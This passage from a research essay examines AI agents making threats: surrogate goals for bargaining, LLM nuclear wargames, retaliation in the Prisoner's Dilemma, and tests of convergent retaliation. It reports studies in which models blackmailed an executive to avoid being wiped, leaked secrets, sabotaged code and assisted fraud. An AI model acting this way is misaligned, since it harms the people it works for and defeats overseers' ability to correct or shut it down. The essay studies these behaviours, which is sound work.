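A surrogate goal also limits the damage from threats. The owner of an AI agent gives it an additional goal, such as preventing other people from burning their own money. An extortionist can then threaten to burn money instead of threatening to harm the owner. If the agent refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined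 the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post.

In the seizure game, the rival could threaten to destroy something of its own instead of sabotaging the agent's servers. Suppose that carrying out this threat also leaves the rival with −5, and that the agent gives in to either threat 60 per cent of the time. The rival averages 0.4 whichever threat it makes. But when the agent refuses the new threat, it is left with 10 instead of 3 by its original standard, so its average rises from 4.8 to 7.6. The rival needs a small additional reason to switch, and the agent can provide one by giving in slightly more often to the new threat.

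Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount of money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount.

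The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario and compared these methods:

- They explained surrogate goals to the model in a prompt and told it to adopt one.
- They fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples, so that it responded to both kinds of threat in the same way.
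- They divided the task into three separate prompts. The model first decided whether it faced a surrogate threat, then translated any such threat into an ordinary one, and finally responded to the translation without seeing the original.
- They used the same three steps with a model fine-tuned for translation.

They also checked for side effects. One test used 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning and nobody had made a threat. A model with a surrogate goal should behave in these scenarios just as it did before it was given that goal.

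| Method | Match between responses to surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in behaviour when nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5% with written reasoning, more than 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9% |
| Three separate prompts | Close second | 1% to 5%, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the method with separate prompts because it had the fewest side effects. If a model's prompt reveals that the threat is a surrogate, the model might give in less often, since nothing bad would happen to its owner. Separate prompts keep this information out of the step where the model chooses its response. But the method worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

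The models in the study, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by the time it appeared in 2026. The researchers also had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before testing them. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers prompted them not to. The results therefore show that developers can implement a surrogate goal fairly accurately in simple cases, but they don't show that models would adopt one by themselves.

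The experiment also didn't include threateners who could choose what to threaten. In practice, an extortionist would have to know about the surrogate goal and believe that the agent cared as much about burning money as about its owner's business. The models could only give in or refuse. A real target might also respond to hostile advertisements with its own, but it would have no obvious equivalent response to burning money. Harm to third parties raises a similar difficulty.

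An owner who knows that a surrogate goal has made threats harmless may be tempted to tell the agent to hold out for more. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that it may be important to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that an agent with something to lose decides how much to demand.

Surrogate goals would also do little against spite. They work on extortionists who want the agent's resources and don't mind which threat they use to get them. A vengeful rival wants the agent to suffer, so it would get no satisfaction from burning its own money instead of harming the agent.

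## How current AI models make threats and retaliate

In the surrogate-goal experiments, language models only received threats. Other researchers have let models threaten or punish others in simulated nuclear crises, repeated games and fictional companies.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

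Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. The side that acted more aggressively usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally turning into something more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

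At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and a model threatened the other side's cities in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises Payne for still describing GPT-5.2 in places as willing to choose all-out war.

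GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games that had no deadline and won six of the eight that did. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with a deadline. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had given it a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit. But the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. In one, the models read that whoever hesitated faced annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

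### Whether the threats worked

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The figures behind this are:

| What a model did | Share of cases in which the opponent then de-escalated |
|---|---|
| Made a conditional threat (285 cases) | 27% |
| Took any nuclear-level action (268 cases) | 25% |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 18% in the main text, 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix |

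In the other 73 per cent of conditional threats, the opponent either stayed at the same level or escalated. But many of the threats were meant to deter. GPT-5.2, for example, warned an opponent that it would respond to any further advance. An opponent that then stayed where it was may have been complying, but Payne's measure counts this as a failure. Payne also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so the 27 per cent doesn't show whether threats made de-escalation more or less likely.

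GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them. Claude made 34 and carried them out more consistently. Opponents de-escalated after 29 per cent of Claude's threats and 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's, which suggests that credibility mattered little from one turn to the next. The difference in follow-through did show in what opponents wrote about the two models. Claude came to regard GPT-5.2 as a bluffer and pressed its advantage.

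Payne also argues that conflict can speed up when both sides find each other credible. When Claude played itself, both sides had high credibility, and the game went nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But GPT-5.2 also had high credibility when it played itself, and that game lasted all 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon. These were single games with different scenarios, so they are very weak evidence about the effect of credibility in general.

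No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list of actions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most conciliatory action that any model took was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis, which models chose 6.9 per cent of the time. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming, but the rules partly explain it. A side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, and the scenarios included warnings that backing down would bring disaster, so the models had little reason to expect any benefit from conceding.

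The game's rules also favoured carrying out threats, because a threat against cities had its full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne's observation that models gained credibility by acting rather than signalling is therefore partly a result of the rules.

The accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and opponents tended to treat them as deliberate aggression. Payne's prompts invited models to consider telling the other side about an accident, but no model ever said its action was unintended, and some hoped to benefit from the fear their accidents caused. An agent that retaliates against such opponents will sometimes do so by mistake, punishing an accident that the opponent could have explained in a single message.

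### Retaliation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

A simpler game makes it easier to see whether models retaliate when it is useful. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mostly against classic strategies such as tit for tat. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave a short reason for each. They were instructed to maximise their total score and were given the probability that the match would end after each round.

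That chance determines whether threatening retaliation can keep players cooperating. With the payoffs that Press and Dyson used, even a threat to defect forever works only if another round is at least 50 per cent likely. If the match has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, steady cooperation earns an average of 4 points, while betraying an opponent who then defects forever earns about 5.3.

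The table shows how often two of the models cooperated after each of two results:

| Chance of the match ending after each round | Model | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | GPT-4o-mini | 99.2% | 15.5% |
| 10% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 3.4% |
| 25% | GPT-4o-mini | 99.5% | 18.5% |
| 25% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 16.7% |
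| 75% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% |

In long matches, both models usually punished a betrayal, and Gemini almost always did. In very short matches, Gemini defected regardless of what its opponent had done, so its defections were not retaliation. This is consistent with a player that retaliates only when the match is likely to last long enough to make it worthwhile. In nearly all of the reasons it gave in the short matches, Gemini mentioned how soon the match might end.

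GPT-4o-mini didn't adapt in this way. It cooperated in 95.7 per cent of its decisions in the short matches, and Gemini and a suspicious version of tit for tat drove it out of the tournament. It still retaliated five of the six times an opponent exploited it in those matches, although this was unlikely to change the opponent's behaviour.

A third model, Claude 3 Haiku, played only in the last tournament, which had long matches and included the other two models. It was the most forgiving of the three, cooperating 62.6 per cent of the time after being exploited, compared with 47.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 9.1 per cent for Gemini. It finished ahead of GPT-4o-mini and slightly behind Gemini, so a readiness to punish wasn't essential to doing well against those opponents.

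These models are old now. Like the other Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the tournaments don't test whether a player would accept a loss to punish its opponent.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

The best-known threats by AI models come from a 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops Claude. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. Alex could read all the company's emails and send emails itself. From the emails, it learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to wipe it at 5 p.m. and replace it with another system, and that he was having an affair.

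In the main version, the model's instructions were to serve American interests, while the company was moving towards a more global outlook that the replacement would share. A second version gave the model no goal, and the emails explained that the replacement would have the same priorities and simply perform better. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. These are the blackmail rates for half of the models:

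| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the model's planned replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

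The blackmail was compellence, because Alex demanded that Kyle cancel a wipe already scheduled for a fixed time. It wasn't retaliation, because Kyle hadn't yet done anything to Alex. By the baseline used here, it was also extortion, because giving in would leave Kyle worse off than if Alex had never existed. He would have his secret in both cases, but if he gave in he would also be stuck with a system he didn't want. Alex was trying to avoid a loss rather than take something new, though, and an agent that believed it was entitled to go on running might regard the same message as self-defence.

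Anthropic counted how often models made the threat but didn't test whether they would carry it out if Kyle refused. A wiped model can't send emails, so it would have had to expose him before the 5 p.m. wipe or schedule the message to go out later. Either would have taken almost no effort. The study therefore doesn't show whether models would punish someone when doing so would leave them worse off.

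Some models harmed Kyle without making a demand. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole company about the affair, hoping the scandal would stop him from shutting the model down. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to his wife so that a crisis at home would distract him from the wipe. Both models were trying to keep Kyle from acting against them, which is closer to defence than to revenge.

The researchers had refined the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave, and had left the models few alternatives, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside experiments.

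### What later models do

Later Claude models blackmail much less in these tests. According to the website Blockport, Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after it was trained on artificial scenarios similar to the tests, but it still did worse than a Claude Opus model in situations unlike the training scenarios. In related training experiments, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 22 per cent to about 3 per cent when the training examples showed the assistant refusing and explaining why the behaviour would be wrong.

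According to a copy of Anthropic's write-up on MarketNews, the company got the same improvement from a small set of examples in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Those examples have little in common with the blackmail test, so the model is less likely to have merely learned to recognise the test.

This counts against the idea that capable models will use extortion however they are trained. It doesn't refute the convergence thesis, because Omohundro's drives are tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them, and here developers set out to counteract one. A low rate may also be misleading if models can tell they are being tested. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being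 tested.

Models still misbehave in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four new failures, none of them blackmail, in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers.

### Reasoning, imitation or framing

A model might make a threat because it has worked out that the threat will help it achieve a goal. It might instead be continuing a story as human writers usually would, or doing what the scenario seems designed to elicit. These explanations overlap, since a model that imitates a cunning strategist will also make plans, but they imply different behavior when the details of the scenario change.

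Some of the results look like instrumental reasoning. Models in Anthropic's study blackmailed people only when they had something to lose or a goal to defend, and many wrote that they were using the affair as leverage to prevent the wipe. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed anyone when it had no assigned goal and its replacement shared the company's priorities. Gemini stopped retaliating in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the game was likely to end soon. A model's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its answer, as Anthropic points out, so the changes in behaviour are better evidence than the explanations.

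Claude Opus 4's behaviour is harder to explain as instrumental reasoning. It blackmailed 86 per cent of the time even when its replacement was a better system with the same priorities. Such a replacement would pursue the agent's goal, so the agent has no instrumental reason to resist. Some models doubted that the replacement really had the same priorities, which would make resistance more sensible. Others wrote that self-preservation was essential or invented a rule that allowed it. Those answers seem more like an attitude picked up in training than a conclusion about what would serve a goal.

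*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes escalation in AI wargames to models being trained on much more text about deterrence theory and coercive strategy than about de-escalation. If this explanation is right, details of a scenario that resemble particular training texts should affect how often a model makes threats, even when they don't affect what a threat would achieve.

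*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on this. It is a joint project of Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions about 151 invented situations. In the questions about crises, models recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and the use of nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent.

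The researchers put different countries into otherwise identical situations. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference may not be bias, since countries have different nuclear policies, and models advising China often cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Either way, the models' answers depended on what they had learned about real countries as well as on the situation in front of them.

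Sentences that emphasised a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike had less effect, raising the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the eight models. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of questions. In 24 per cent of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. A model with a settled disposition to threaten would presumably be more consistent.

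The benchmark also tested whether models would advise countries without nuclear weapons to try to get them. Every model advised against it in at least 99 per cent of its answers. An adviser concerned only with deterrence would presumably recommend it sometimes, since a nuclear weapon is the most powerful deterrent a state can have. The models seem to follow a widely held norm against the spread of nuclear weapons, regardless of how useful having one might be.

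The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models play a game in which only one side had nuclear weapons and could win outright by launching them, and changed only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Launching wins in either language, so a calculation of what the strike would achieve can't explain the difference.

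How a model's task is framed also affects whether it escalates. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that most of the models they put in charge of invented countries escalated, in rare cases as far as nuclear war. League and Dawson expected something similar in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), in which AI players ran two nuclear powers with a border dispute. At first the players set their own aims, and they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game led to nuclear strikes.

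League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets rather than from the models' own dispositions. Their results were at first calmer than Payne's, but they don't claim to know which difference between the studies explains this, because they ran each version only a few times and their players could write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a list.

This result fits instrumental reasoning fairly well, because the players escalated once they had something to win. But the players' assigned objective was to prevail in a dispute, and coercion unsurprisingly helps with that. The convergence thesis also covers goals unrelated to conflict.

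Details in the scenarios may also have prompted models to make threats. Anthropic acknowledges that a story in which an assistant discovers an affair just before its own shutdown may encourage a model to use the information, because readers expect such a detail to matter later in the story. Payne's prompts described one of the leaders as unpredictable and dramatic, and Gemini's remarks about using unpredictability as a tool closely match that description. Payne replies that every model played both leaders, and that the models behaved very differently given the same descriptions. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the descriptions could still have influenced all of them in different ways.

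No single explanation accounts for all of this. The models can evidently work out when a threat would be useful, and some act on it. But how often they make threats also depends heavily on the country, the language and the story, which often have little to do with how useful a threat would be. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns that the benchmark can't show why models answer as they do.

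### What would count as evidence of convergence

A better test would vary the agent's goal and the usefulness of retaliation separately. Researchers could put models in the seizure game and assign them goals unrelated to conflict, such as forecasting the weather, translating books or calculating digits of pi. They could then change how likely another encounter is, whether anyone will hear about a punishment, and details that shouldn't matter, such as names and language. The three likeliest causes of retaliation would produce different patterns:

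| Change to the game | If the model retaliates because it is useful | If the model has a settled disposition | If the model imitates human stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a different, unrelated goal | No change | No change | May change with the character the goal suggests |
| No further encounters are likely | It stops | It continues | Depends on whether the story invites revenge |
| Nobody will learn of the punishment | It stops | It continues | Depends on whether the story invites revenge |
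| The names or language are different | No change | No change | Likely to change |

If one punishment deters all later rivals, retaliation is worthwhile only when the chance of another encounter is above about 43 per cent, as calculated earlier. If a model retaliated when that chance was 80 per cent but not when it was 20 per cent, whatever its goal, that would be good evidence that retaliatory conduct is convergent. If it retaliated equally often in both cases, the usefulness of retaliation wouldn't explain its behaviour.

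Testing whether agents converge on a disposition to retaliate requires a further experiment, in which the agent can commit to retaliating before the rival moves. Suppose the agent could install a device that rivals can see and that retaliates automatically after any seizure. If the device deterred 60 per cent of rivals who would otherwise steal, the agent would average 7.2 with it and 6 without it. If the device deterred only 30 per cent, the agent would average 5.1 with it. An agent that commits itself for instrumental reasons should install the device in the first case but not in the second. If it could instead buy a lock that left it with 9, it should choose the lock in both cases. The thesis would gain support if more capable models made these choices more reliably when given many different goals, without any hint in the prompt that retaliation was expected.

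Existing experiments cover parts of this question. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the value of future encounters, and one of their two main models responded as theory predicts, but both models had the same goal. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with eight different goals, each in conflict with the plans of the company in the test scenario, and measured how often it leaked secrets to a rival company. It did so with every goal, at rates from 2 per cent when its goal was to put ethical principles first to 84 per cent when its goal was individual autonomy. The experiment did not measure whether the model made threats or punished anyone.

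The small reinforcement learners that discovered extortion by trial and error were not trained on human writing, so they can't have copied it from there. But their only goal was a higher score. Nobody has yet shown that a language model will accept a loss to punish a rival because doing so protects an unrelated goal.
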